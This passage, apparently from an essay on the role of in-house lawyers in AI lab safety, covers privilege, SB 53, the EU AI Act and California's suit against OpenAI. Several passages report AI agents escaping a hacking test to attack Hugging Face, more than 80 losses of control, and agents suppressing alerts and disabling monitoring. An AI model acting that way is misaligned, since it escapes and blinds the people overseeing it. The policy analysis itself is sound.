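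GM's legal department had started seeing the accidents in early 2006. *A Failure to Start*, an article in ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, describes how GM lawyers sat on the committees that decided whether to settle claims. To settle a claim sensibly, a lawyer has to ask why the crash happened and how a jury would see it. The department therefore regularly received information about fatal accidents that most engineers didn't have. In several cases, the outside law firms defending GM also warned that it might have to pay punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and are added to the victim's compensation.

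Such a warning is also evidence about safety, because a jury is most likely to punish a company that knew about a danger and did little. A lawyer who treats the warning only as an estimate of cost will want to settle before trial, and the settlement may end the inquiry into what caused the crash. A review on the legal website Jotwell suggests that many of the lawyers GM fired were thinking like litigators, whose job is to defend the client in a dispute. A lawyer advising a client has a different job, which may include telling the company that its product is dangerous and should be fixed.

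Michael Millikin, GM's general counsel, had worked there for 37 years. He told the Senate in *Testimony of Michael P. Millikin* (Millikin, 2014) that he first learned of the defect in the first week of February 2014, about eight years after his department started seeing the claims. "Had I learned about it earlier, I would have taken action earlier," he said. GM did recall the cars that same year, which gives his claim some support, though it is easy to make in hindsight.

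GM dismissed 15 employees, including a senior lawyer responsible for product liability cases, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). Valukas cleared Millikin and the chief executive and found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up. He described a defect that passed through "an astonishing number of committees" with no identifiable decision-maker. The ACC Docket article suggests he may have been too lenient on the senior lawyers, who had become isolated from their staff.

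The same article defends the junior lawyers. Some thought their job included spotting patterns in the claims, others didn't, and no written policy settled the question. One junior lawyer raised the possibility of a recall, was told that the engineers were already working on the problem, and came away thinking the lawyers had done all they could. People are reluctant to raise a false alarm, especially when the company is close to bankruptcy, as GM was for part of this period. A lawyer who had told the responsible committee might reasonably have felt they had done their duty.

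According to the article, it is also doubtful that anyone could have seen a pattern. In its invented example, yearly claims about the ignition go 3, 5, 7, 8, 8, 10, 12 while claims about four other parts drift up and down. The article argues that such a series might be chance, and that a lawyer would have trouble picking it out. Claims can also rise because lawyers for accident victims have heard about a successful case. But in this example, ignition claims quadruple while the total for all five parts rises by only about 40%, from 96 to 134. If the true rate were constant, chance would produce a rise this steady only about once in 200 tries.

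A company that tracked 200 parts would expect about one such false alarm, so the series doesn't prove that the ignition is defective. But it is enough reason to call an engineer, especially when people are dying. The lawyers only needed to make sure that someone was looking for the cause urgently enough, not to establish it themselves.

Millikin later ordered his staff to bring him every case involving a death or serious injury before settlement or trial, and to focus on any unresolved engineering question. He also assigned a senior lawyer, who reported directly to him, to the vice president for vehicle safety. An AI lab could adopt both measures cheaply. Its lawyers see lawsuits, complaints and incident notices from many projects, while each research team may see only its own.

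GM's lawyers had years of claims to learn from because many people drove the cars and the accidents happened one at a time, but a single AI training run could cause a disaster with no earlier claims on file. Escapes from testing do at least leave a record to study. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. But few of these incidents would reach the lawyers as claims unless someone outside the company noticed the harm and complained.

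### How privilege can work against safety

Legal privilege covers legal advice but not the underlying facts. A lab can't make a dangerous test result secret by emailing it to its general counsel. A court can still order the company to hand over the original result and can question the person who ran the test. But privilege can affect which results people write down, how they word them and who can read them.

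When the District of Columbia sued Meta over harm to young users of its social networks, for example, it asked for communications between the company's researchers and lawyers. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the District's Superior Court ruled that Meta could not use privilege to withhold some of them. She found that, to reduce the company's liability, Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers.

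Williams relied on the crime-fraud exception. Privilege doesn't cover communications in which a client uses a lawyer's services to commit or continue a crime or fraud, though a client who confesses a past fraud and asks for a defence normally keeps the protection. The exception depends on the client's purpose, so it can apply even if the lawyer is innocent. The party seeking the documents has to offer some evidence of a crime or fraud but doesn't have to prove it as it would at trial. The ruling therefore decided who could see the documents but not whether Meta had broken the law.

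Meta disputed the judge's account, saying that these were routine and appropriate discussions between lawyers and their client, and that nobody had deleted or destroyed research findings. Part of this answer is reasonable. Lawyers often review research before it circulates, and a researcher who has interviewed twenty teenagers shouldn't claim to know what is happening to millions. But even if nobody deletes a finding, researchers can leave it out of the report or never run the study that would have produced it.

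The same thing could happen at an AI lab. Suppose a test suggests that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a lawyer asks the team to describe the result more vaguely in case a court reads the report. The next team may then conclude from the report that the model is safe enough for wide internal use. The vaguer wording would protect the company in a lawsuit over the harm, but it would also make it harder for colleagues to prevent that harm.

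The crime-fraud exception would probably not help in such a case. If the training run is dangerous but legal, and the company isn't deceiving anyone about it, there is no crime or fraud to trigger the exception. Even when the exception applies, it usually comes too late, because a judge rules on it after somebody has sued and asked for the documents. By then the lab may have trained several more models.

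Cybersecurity offers better evidence of what privilege does inside companies. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that when a company suffers a break-in, its lawyers often take charge of the technical investigation to keep the findings privileged. Some lawyers told investigators not to recommend improvements in writing, or not to write a report at all. Others restricted which of the company's own staff could see the conclusions. These practices could leave the people responsible for preventing further break-ins knowing less about what had gone wrong.

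OpenAI used a similar arrangement after the Hugging Face attack. It described the security firm CrowdStrike as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel". Companies often hire investigators through lawyers so they can claim legal privilege over the work. OpenAI did publish a long technical report, and METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their own findings about the models' behaviour. But privilege generally lets a company choose which of its lawyers' findings to release, and companies are more likely to release the ones that make them look competent.

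### Whether people would confide without privilege

The main argument for privilege is that people would tell lawyers less without it. The US Supreme Court accepted this argument for companies in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). The general counsel of a drug company had sent managers a questionnaire about suspicious payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities wanted the answers. The court held that privilege covered the answers. It reasoned that a company needs legal advice to obey complicated laws, and that its lawyers can't give that advice without facts that often only employees well below the top know.

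Suppose an engineer at an AI lab has left an agent with more access than it should have and is worried about the consequences. If anything she tells the lab's lawyer could appear in a lawsuit, she may keep quiet, or her manager may tell her to. The argument for privilege is that it makes her more likely to ask for advice, and the lawyer can then tell her to cut off the access. If she would otherwise have kept quiet, the public loses nothing on this argument, because without privilege there would have been no conversation for a court to discover.

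The weakness of this argument is that the privilege belongs to the company. OpenAI or Anthropic could decide to give an employee's account to prosecutors, and the employee couldn't prevent it. Company lawyers are supposed to explain this before a sensitive interview. An engineer who fears for her job also gains little from privilege, because the lawyer can repeat what she says to the managers who might fire her. Privilege probably encourages managers, who worry about the company's liability, more than engineers, who worry about their own.

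People also record or share much of the important information without any promise of legal secrecy. OpenAI's responders investigated the June 27 alert because a monitoring tool had raised it, and GM's engineers discussed the stalling in their own committees. People who build things have to discuss what goes wrong. Privilege matters most for what they would otherwise not say, such as an admission that someone had ignored a warning.

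Still, some people do speak more freely to a lawyer. The lawyer can pass a warning to the general counsel, the safety team or the board without losing privilege, provided that it goes only to people who need it and stays confidential. GM's lawyers could have told Millikin at any time. A separate professional duty of confidentiality limits what a lawyer may tell outsiders, with exceptions that vary from state to state. The argument for privilege is therefore strongest at a company that acts on what its lawyers report.

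To illustrate the tradeoff with invented numbers, suppose a lab has 100 hazards that only its engineers know about. They report 60 of them to the lawyers with privilege, and 40 without it. Without privilege, outsiders also eventually read the lawyers' files and get a quarter of the reported hazards that the company ignored fixed. If the company acts on half of what its lawyers report, 30 hazards are fixed with privilege and 25 without it (20 by the company and 5 through outsiders). If the company acts on only one report in ten, 6 are fixed with privilege and 13 without it.

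With these numbers, privilege makes the public safer if the company acts on more than a third of the warnings. A quarter is probably too high for the outsiders, since lawsuits are slow and lawyers who expected others to read their files would write less in them. But the calculation ignores the harm Schwarcz and his colleagues found, that efforts to preserve privilege keep information from the company's own technical staff. It also assumes the company would act on the same share of warnings with or without privilege, though executives might act on more if they expected a court to read the warnings later.

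An AI lab can avoid some of the conflict by keeping the technical record separate from the legal advice. Engineers would describe what a model did in plain language and send that record to the safety team before any lawyer edited it. The lawyers would get the same record and could still advise in confidence about liability and whom to notify. Some executives will dislike that a court could obtain the record, but if the lawyers can't get a dangerous project stopped, it may be the only account of the warning that anyone outside the company can ever get.

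## Unsafe work that is not illegal

A lawyer who learns of a dangerous training run in time still needs an objection that colleagues will accept. The best one is usually that the run is illegal, because managers expect the lawyer to know the law better than they do. A lawyer who objects that the run is dangerous has to argue technical questions with the researchers who built the model, and will usually lose. Kovite, in a guide to hiring lawyers, is wary of candidates who treat risk as a moral matter, and many executives probably feel the same way.

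A lawyer who can't point to a rule against a dangerous test can still warn about negligence. A company can be liable for careless work that hurts someone even if the work breaks no specific rule, so almost any dangerous test carries some risk of a lawsuit. But executives accept possible costs all the time, so they can dismiss this warning more easily than a lawyer's statement that the law forbids what they are about to do.

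### Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were errors that contradicted its policies, and it removed them after Reuters asked about them.

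Meta's lawyers had therefore approved the standards after reading them, or at least after having the chance to. They may have missed a few lines in a very long document. They may also have read the lines and found no law against them, since hardly any American law in 2025 dealt specifically with how a chatbot may talk to a child. General consumer-protection law might have given a determined lawyer grounds to object, so the lack of a specific rule is only one possible explanation. Either way, the legal department approved a document containing lines that Meta disowned as soon as a reporter asked about them.

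California has since passed a more specific law, SB 1119, which the governor signed in September 2026 to protect minors who use companion chatbots. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), it requires independent child safety audits and lets a child who suffers actual harm, or the child's parents, sue. A lawyer reviewing the same passage today could probably cite it. But the law came a year after the Reuters report, and even longer after the standards themselves. Lawmakers can wait for harm before they act when it builds up slowly, but not when the first accident could kill thousands of people.

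### Rules that reach model development

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already apply to the development of the most capable models, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 1, 2027. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI labs, sets out the main duties. The New York penalties below are those Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the European fines come from Article 101 of the AI Act.

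| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Much the same, with a more detailed framework | Assess and manage severe risks, by following the code or in another adequate way |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
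| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations, so it can apply before there is anything to release. Companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year have stricter duties, including publishing a framework. These larger companies must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This gives their lawyers a regular reason to ask about internal use.

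The law is narrow because it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The faulty General Motors ignition switch wouldn't have met this definition, even though the company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths, because those people died in many separate crashes.

The reporting duty applies to what SB 53 calls a critical safety incident. There are four kinds:

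- a catastrophic risk that comes true and causes harm
- a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone
- a theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that kills or injures someone
- a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

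The attack on Hugging Face wasn't obviously any of these. Nobody is known to have died or been hurt, and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion, which leaves deception. The agents got around their restrictions during a test of hacking, which is not quite a test of deception, but a lawyer would also have to decide whether they had deceived OpenAI or merely escaped. A cautious lawyer would probably report such an event, though a combative one might not. OpenAI later disclosed, in October 2026, that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which seems to fit the fourth kind better.

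The length of the deadline matters too. If OpenAI had recognised the June 27 alert about its hacking test as a reportable incident, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 12, the day after the agents first compromised Hugging Face. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on June 30. To write a report to an emergency office, someone would have had to find out what the agents were doing and explain why the test was still running, although the report by itself wouldn't have stopped them.

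Both California deadlines start when the company discovers the incident, so a company that searches its records less has fewer deadlines to meet. That is an awkward incentive, given that evidence of one Anthropic incident sat in the company's records for about seven months. But a deadline also means that engineers have to tell someone who can judge whether an event must be reported. The reporting duty may do more good by informing lawyers than by informing the state.

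Europe's code of practice covers development in more detail. Companies that sign it must track and report serious incidents, and must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights, to the European AI Office within five days. They must also protect their models against insider threats, which under the code include a model that tries to copy itself out of the company. A lawyer at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, which have all signed, can cite that rule about a model still in training. Meta declined to sign, so it must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's requirements.

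But the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI's lawyers could therefore argue that the Act didn't cover the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Regulators might answer that a company's duties for the models it sells extend to how it develops and tests them.

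### Rules that the company writes for itself

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" matters such as cybersecurity and risk assessment, and then to do what it described, but the law mostly doesn't specify how safe a model has to be. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this design, arguing that AI changes so quickly that detailed legal standards might soon be obsolete, and that the companies have much of the technical knowledge needed to write better ones. The law relies on companies to design their own practices and gives the government some power to check them. According to the report, California still has to decide, among other things, how much detail the developers' frameworks should contain.

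That choice matters a great deal to a lawyer who wants to object. A framework might commit the company to pausing training if a model completes more than half of a named set of hacking tasks, until two specified safeguards are in place. If a model completes 60% of the tasks and training continues without those safeguards, the company has clearly broken its promise. It would be very hard to show a breach if the company had promised only to consider appropriate mitigations for models with significant hacking ability.

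A lawyer trying to keep the company out of trouble will prefer the vaguer promise, and that preference should be stronger now that SB 53 makes such promises binding. Breaking a precise promise used to put mainly the company's reputation at risk, but now it can also lead to a penalty and supply evidence for other lawsuits. So a law meant to hold companies to their safety promises may encourage them to promise less. New York's requirement for a more detailed framework encourages precision, as do safety researchers who want clear thresholds. In-house lawyers could also argue for precision. They will face less resistance if they insist on a precise rule while the framework is still a draft, months before anyone knows which model will trigger it, than if they try to halt a finished model.

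The company can also loosen its own rules. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, but sets no standard for the justification. The best-known example of a lab doing this is Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause training if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 dropped the unconditional commitment and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

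One reason Anthropic gave was that tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Another was that governments had not followed with rules for everyone, and a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. In exchange, it promised a public roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

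The argument about competitors is serious, and a company that admits it won't keep a promise is more honest than one that quietly breaks it. The new reports also give compliance staff more to check. But before the revision, a lawyer at Anthropic who thought the safeguards for a new model were inadequate could say, "We promised to pause." Now the lawyer has to argue about what competitors are doing and whether a pause would help, and executives will feel at least as qualified as any lawyer to judge those questions.

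It is also unclear how far the old promise was ever legally binding. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so breaking a voluntary promise could still cause legal trouble. But lawyers could object most directly on legal grounds to a breach of the compliance framework, which they had the most reason to write cautiously.

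OpenAI also has two documents, and they are central to an accusation against it. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May. In it, the company says that it will assess each new model for four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It will assign the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and each tier calls for different safeguards. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6, as a preview in June and in full in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards, the reports that accompany new models, mentioned the tiers.

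OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had evaluated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for hacking, the highest level. OpenAI says the newer document explains how existing practices fit particular regulations. The Midas Project replies that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment for loss of control, the danger that became public in July when OpenAI's agents escaped.

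These are a watchdog's allegations, and the reported evidence is that the tiers are missing from the system cards. OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them, but SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model, so that defence would raise the question of why the summaries left the tiers out. A better defence may be that the Preparedness evaluations satisfy the law under another name. The main dispute would then be about loss of control, for which OpenAI would have to point to an equivalent assessment.

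An in-house lawyer is well placed to catch a missing risk tier. It takes no technical knowledge to notice that the company's framework promises a tier for loss of control and that a model doesn't have one, and the objection is hard to dismiss. Getting the tier assigned might also have made the company safer. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 preview in June, soon after one of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. Anyone assigning a tier for loss of control then would have had good reason to ask other teams for such evidence, though nobody can say whether that would have prevented the attack, which came mainly from a different, unreleased model.

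### What a violation costs

A maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is very small for a leading lab. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, and it has presumably grown since. At $20 billion a year, the company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Even for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, with revenue just above $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

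Suppose following the framework would delay a release by a week, and the delay would cost OpenAI only 1% of that week's revenue. That is nearly $4 million, almost four times the largest penalty for one violation. An executive who cared only about money would release the model on schedule and pay the penalty. A European fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million on the same revenue, which is enough to change that decision if the executive thinks there is much chance of having to pay it.

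Few executives consider only the fine. Breaking a law can upset customers, insurers and government buyers, and a state investigation does more harm through lost time and embarrassment than a $1 million penalty. A lawyer can also object that a company shouldn't break the law whatever the penalty, and many managers will agree. Still, SB 53 is more useful for establishing that something is a violation than for deterring it with a fine.

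### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other escapes. He relied on much older laws, not only on one written for AI. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance. Bonta described the principle behind the suit as "Don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards."

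The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment they could break out of, and that it removed or left out safeguards that it builds into its public products. According to the complaint, the company told the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but it "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The state wants civil penalties, a court order changing how OpenAI works, and for the company to give up profits from the practices at issue, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

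OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, and to its stronger safeguards. The complaint gives only the state's side, which OpenAI can contest, and a judge may reject the legal theory even if the state's facts are correct.

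The Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. An unlawful practice breaks another law, and a fraudulent one is likely to deceive the public. The state's claim that OpenAI exaggerated its control over its tests fits the fraudulent category fairly easily. The "unfair" category is the most interesting for an in-house lawyer because a practice can be unfair even if no other law forbids it. California courts have not settled on one test for unfairness. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, while others ask whether it goes against a policy that the legislature has already adopted, and SB 53 might supply such a policy.

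A public nuisance unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community. The usual examples are pollution and blocked roads, but plaintiffs in California have tried to apply the idea more broadly before, with mixed results. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld a ruling that paint companies had created a nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was harmful. In 2021, a judge in Orange County rejected a nuisance case against makers of opioid painkillers. An attack on one company's servers may look less like a community-wide harm than lead paint in thousands of houses. The state would presumably answer that more than 80 losses of control put everyone with a connected computer at risk.

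How much a win would help in-house lawyers depends on the kind of ruling. If the trial court ordered OpenAI to meet specific conditions before testing a model's hacking ability, OpenAI's lawyers would have the strongest basis for objecting. They could tell a research director that starting the test without meeting those conditions would put the company in contempt of court. Lawyers at other labs could point to the order as a warning, but a trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts. A published decision by an appeals court would bind California's trial courts. A lawyer at Anthropic or Google could then say that testing a dangerous model in an insecure sandbox is itself an unfair practice, even if the company's framework permits it.

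The case could also end in a settlement, as many such cases do. OpenAI might then accept detailed conditions without admitting wrongdoing. Its lawyers could enforce those conditions inside the company, but lawyers at other labs could only cite them as an example of what the state can demand.

Lawyers can already make some use of the suit. Telling a manager that the attorney general has sued OpenAI over the same kind of work is a weaker objection than saying a court has forbidden it, but the manager can't dismiss the case as imaginary. The state is also watching other companies. When Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, it said it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

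The potential penalties are also larger. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, compared with SB 53's $1 million, but a court can count many violations when a company misleads the public. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. It is unclear how a court would count unsafe tests or misleading safety statements by an AI lab.

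For safety, the grounds on which the state wins its suit may matter almost as much as whether it wins. If it wins mainly because OpenAI promised strict control and didn't deliver it, the suit could have a bad effect on how labs write about safety, because the easiest way for other companies to protect themselves would be to promise less. Their lawyers would delete confident sentences from safety frameworks and blog posts, and perhaps from internal policies too, since the complaint uses those against OpenAI. Careful wording would offer less protection against a ruling that the testing itself was unfair or a nuisance.

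OpenAI's response to the investigation also shows in-house lawyers in their more familiar role of protecting the company. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, its blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. This is again the state's account, and companies often have legitimate reasons to narrow a subpoena. But legal departments normally manage such responses, so OpenAI's in-house lawyers, who the public might hope would restrain its testing, probably helped limit what the state learned about that testing.

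Four days before the state sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other non-profits filed their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) under the same law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property through the unfair practice.

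### The White House accord and the proposals for stricter rules

In the last days of September 2026, while Bonta's office was investigating, leading AI executives met President Trump in Washington. They endorsed an approach that favours industry self-regulation over government oversight, WilmerHale reported. The accord is only "morally binding", so a lawyer who finds that the company is breaking it can appeal to the executives' consciences and the company's reputation, but could have made roughly the same appeals without it. When Bonta announced his suit, however, he said that AI companies have "a moral and yes, a legal responsibility" to put public safety first, as reported in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026).

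A moral promise can gain some legal force if the company advertises it. A lab that told customers it was following the accord while ignoring it might be deceiving them, and the Unfair Competition Law covers deception. That would be a roundabout way to enforce a safety rule, and it would work only for promises clear enough to show that the lab broke them.

Some companies have asked for stricter laws, at least in public. In August 2026, OpenAI called for amendments to SB 53 that would "expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). In September it supported two new California laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" requirements. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for independent bodies that verify AI systems. AB 1405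 creates a register of people who audit compliance with state law, but not until 2029. A federal bill that OpenAI and Anthropic both support was still before Congress in mid-November.

California's government has since proposed going much further. On November 18, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended that the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards. Companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law.

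If it did, an in-house lawyer could object to a training run by citing a standard that the company hadn't written and couldn't revise. A common standard would also address part of Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause, since its Californian competitors would have to meet the same requirements. It would do less about competitors abroad, and executives could still cite them as a reason to keep training.

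## Independence from the people they must restrain

A lawyer at an AI lab who knows about a dangerous training run, and can cite a rule against it, still has to be willing to object. The managers who would hear the objection usually have a say in the lawyer's pay and prospects. If the lawyer stays silent, people outside the company will probably never find out.

### The company as client

American professional rules make the company the client, so an in-house lawyer can't promise a manager secrecy. Kim points out that a court may require the lawyer to testify against the manager. She writes that the lawyer can properly promise only to listen carefully and not rush to judgment.

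Loyalty to the company is hard to act on because a company can give instructions only through people. A research director who asks for help with a training run is speaking for the company. A lawyer who objects on the company's behalf has to claim to understand its interests better than the director, whose job is to pursue them. That claim is easy to defend if the run is illegal, since managers have no authority to commit the company to breaking the law. If the run is legal but dangerous, it looks like a business decision, which lawyers normally leave to managers.

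*Duties to Organizational Clients* (Simon, 2016) discusses situations in which it is indeterminate what the client is. A related question is what the client's goals are when it is a public benefit corporation, a company that promises to pursue a stated public benefit as well as profit. Anthropic is one, and so is the company that runs OpenAI's main business. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit.

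A lawyer at Anthropic can argue that a training run that endangers the public is against the client's interests even if it is legal and profitable. An executive can answer that the run should go ahead because humanity benefits from having a careful company among the leaders. Delaware courts would rarely settle the argument, because they accept the directors' balancing of interests if it was informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could have approved it. Only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance those interests, so people whom a dangerous model might hurt can't.

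OpenAI's lawyers may have a better argument for a safety delay. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, required its directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. A lawyer who is told that a delay would cost investors too much can reply that the directors aren't allowed to consider that. The executives could still say that the mission requires speed, or that the question isn't about safety.

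### Why lawyers keep quiet

Kim has argued since 2005 that in-house lawyers should act as gatekeepers. She reasons that they already see contracts, disputes and plans in their work, so checking for misconduct takes relatively little extra effort. In her view, most significant frauds also need the cooperation or acquiescence of lawyers inside the company. She grants that lawyers are imperfect gatekeepers, but questions whether anyone else would be better.

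Kim acknowledges that an in-house lawyer feels pressure to obey as an employee, to share managers' aims as their agent, and to conform as a member of a team. At an AI lab, a lawyer might drop a concern because the general counsel told her to. She might also come to want a launch as much as the researchers do, particularly if she owns shares. Or she might notice that twenty people in a meeting seem untroubled and decide that she has misunderstood the risk.

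The last two pressures can keep a lawyer quiet even when nobody has threatened them. From 2003, General Motors had a written policy that its lawyers should take serious, unaddressed safety problems to the general counsel. By 2010, some of them knew about the fatal airbag failures, and outside lawyers had warned them about punitive damages. Yet until December 2013, no GM lawyer told the general counsel that a recall was in question. Kim calls this "curious indifference". The company's investigation found no deliberate cover-up, so protecting the lawyers from dismissal might not have changed much.

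The surveys that Kim cites suggest that lawyers seldom refuse work. In a 1985 report on 224 lawyers, the sociologist Robert Nelson found that about 16% had ever turned down an assignment or potential work because it conflicted with their values. Ten had done so because the client was committing a crime, and one had persuaded a client not to go ahead for ethical reasons. In a 1995 survey of 787 lawyers by John Heinz and colleagues, 20% of those at firms with more than 100 lawyers had refused an assignment over their values, compared with 9% of in-house lawyers.

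These surveys are old, and refusing work is a crude measure of willingness to object, because a lawyer who gets a bad plan changed early never has to refuse it. Much of the gap may exist because a lawyer at a large firm can turn down one client and still have plenty to do, but lacking that freedom itself makes an employee less independent.

Kim's later review of the evidence, *Do Lawyers Make Good Gatekeepers?* (2021), is more encouraging. She concludes that the research is mixed, but that most of it shows that general counsel are "effective (albeit conflicted) gatekeepers". They seem willing to stop serious illegality but tolerate much aggressive and perhaps unethical conduct. For an AI lab, this means that lawyers are most likely to stand firm where the law is clear, and would tend to tolerate a reckless but legal training run.

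To relieve the pressures, Kim would put the legal department under a committee of independent directors, protect in-house lawyers from retaliation, and limit how much of their pay comes in shares. She doesn't expect anyone to enact these changes soon, and she doesn't think they would solve the whole problem.

### Partner and guardian

Ben Heineman, a former general counsel of General Electric, argues in *The GC's Greatest Challenge* (2016) that a lawyer can be both a partner who helps managers succeed and a guardian who restrains them. He thinks each role makes the other more effective. A lawyer who knows the business gets invited to the meetings where executives make decisions, and so hears about a plan while it can still change. Having helped with earlier plans, the lawyer also has credibility when objecting to this one. At an AI lab, a research director is more likely to listen to a lawyer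 who found a lawful way to obtain training data last month than to one who shows up only to forbid things.

Heineman wants the general counsel to ask whether a plan is right as well as whether it is legal, which matters at a company whose most dangerous work may be legal. He also wants the board to oversee the general counsel's hiring and any firing, be closely involved in setting their pay, and meet them without the chief executive at least twice a year. The board should arrange these meetings itself, so that the chief executive doesn't see a request for one as a betrayal. The general counsel should also make allies of the heads of finance, compliance, risk and personnel, since they face much the same pressures.

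Heineman admits that in-house lawyers have often "failed miserably as guardians", as quoted in Corporate Counsel Business Journal. John Coffee, the securities scholar, concludes from the scandals in which they failed that the nature of the job compromises in-house lawyers. Heineman thinks a strong general counsel with a good board and chief executive can escape Coffee's conclusion. But he observes that a general counsel can't fire the chief executive the way a law firm can drop a client. If both the board and the chief executive are bad, the lawyer should resign. That could mean giving up millions of dollars in stock options, according to Delaware Litigation's *In-House Counsel as CEO's Partner* (2016).

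The weakness of Heineman's model is that it depends heavily on the chief executive, whose support he considers necessary. The model should work well against mistakes the chief executive would want to avoid, such as running a hacking test in an insecure sandbox because nobody had checked it. It offers much less protection against a risk the chief executive has considered and wants to take.

### Whether managers would stop talking

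Some critics of Kim's reforms think a more independent lawyer would be less well informed. Kim quotes the law professor Lawrence Hamermesh, who argued that a general counsel whom managers saw as a "cop" would lose "the informal communications from senior managers" that come with trust. Suppose a research lead mentions over lunch that her team may skip a second round of safety tests. A lawyer she trusts can talk her out of it that afternoon. If she thinks the lawyer will report her to the board, she may not mention the plan, and the lawyer will learn of it only after the model is running, if at all.

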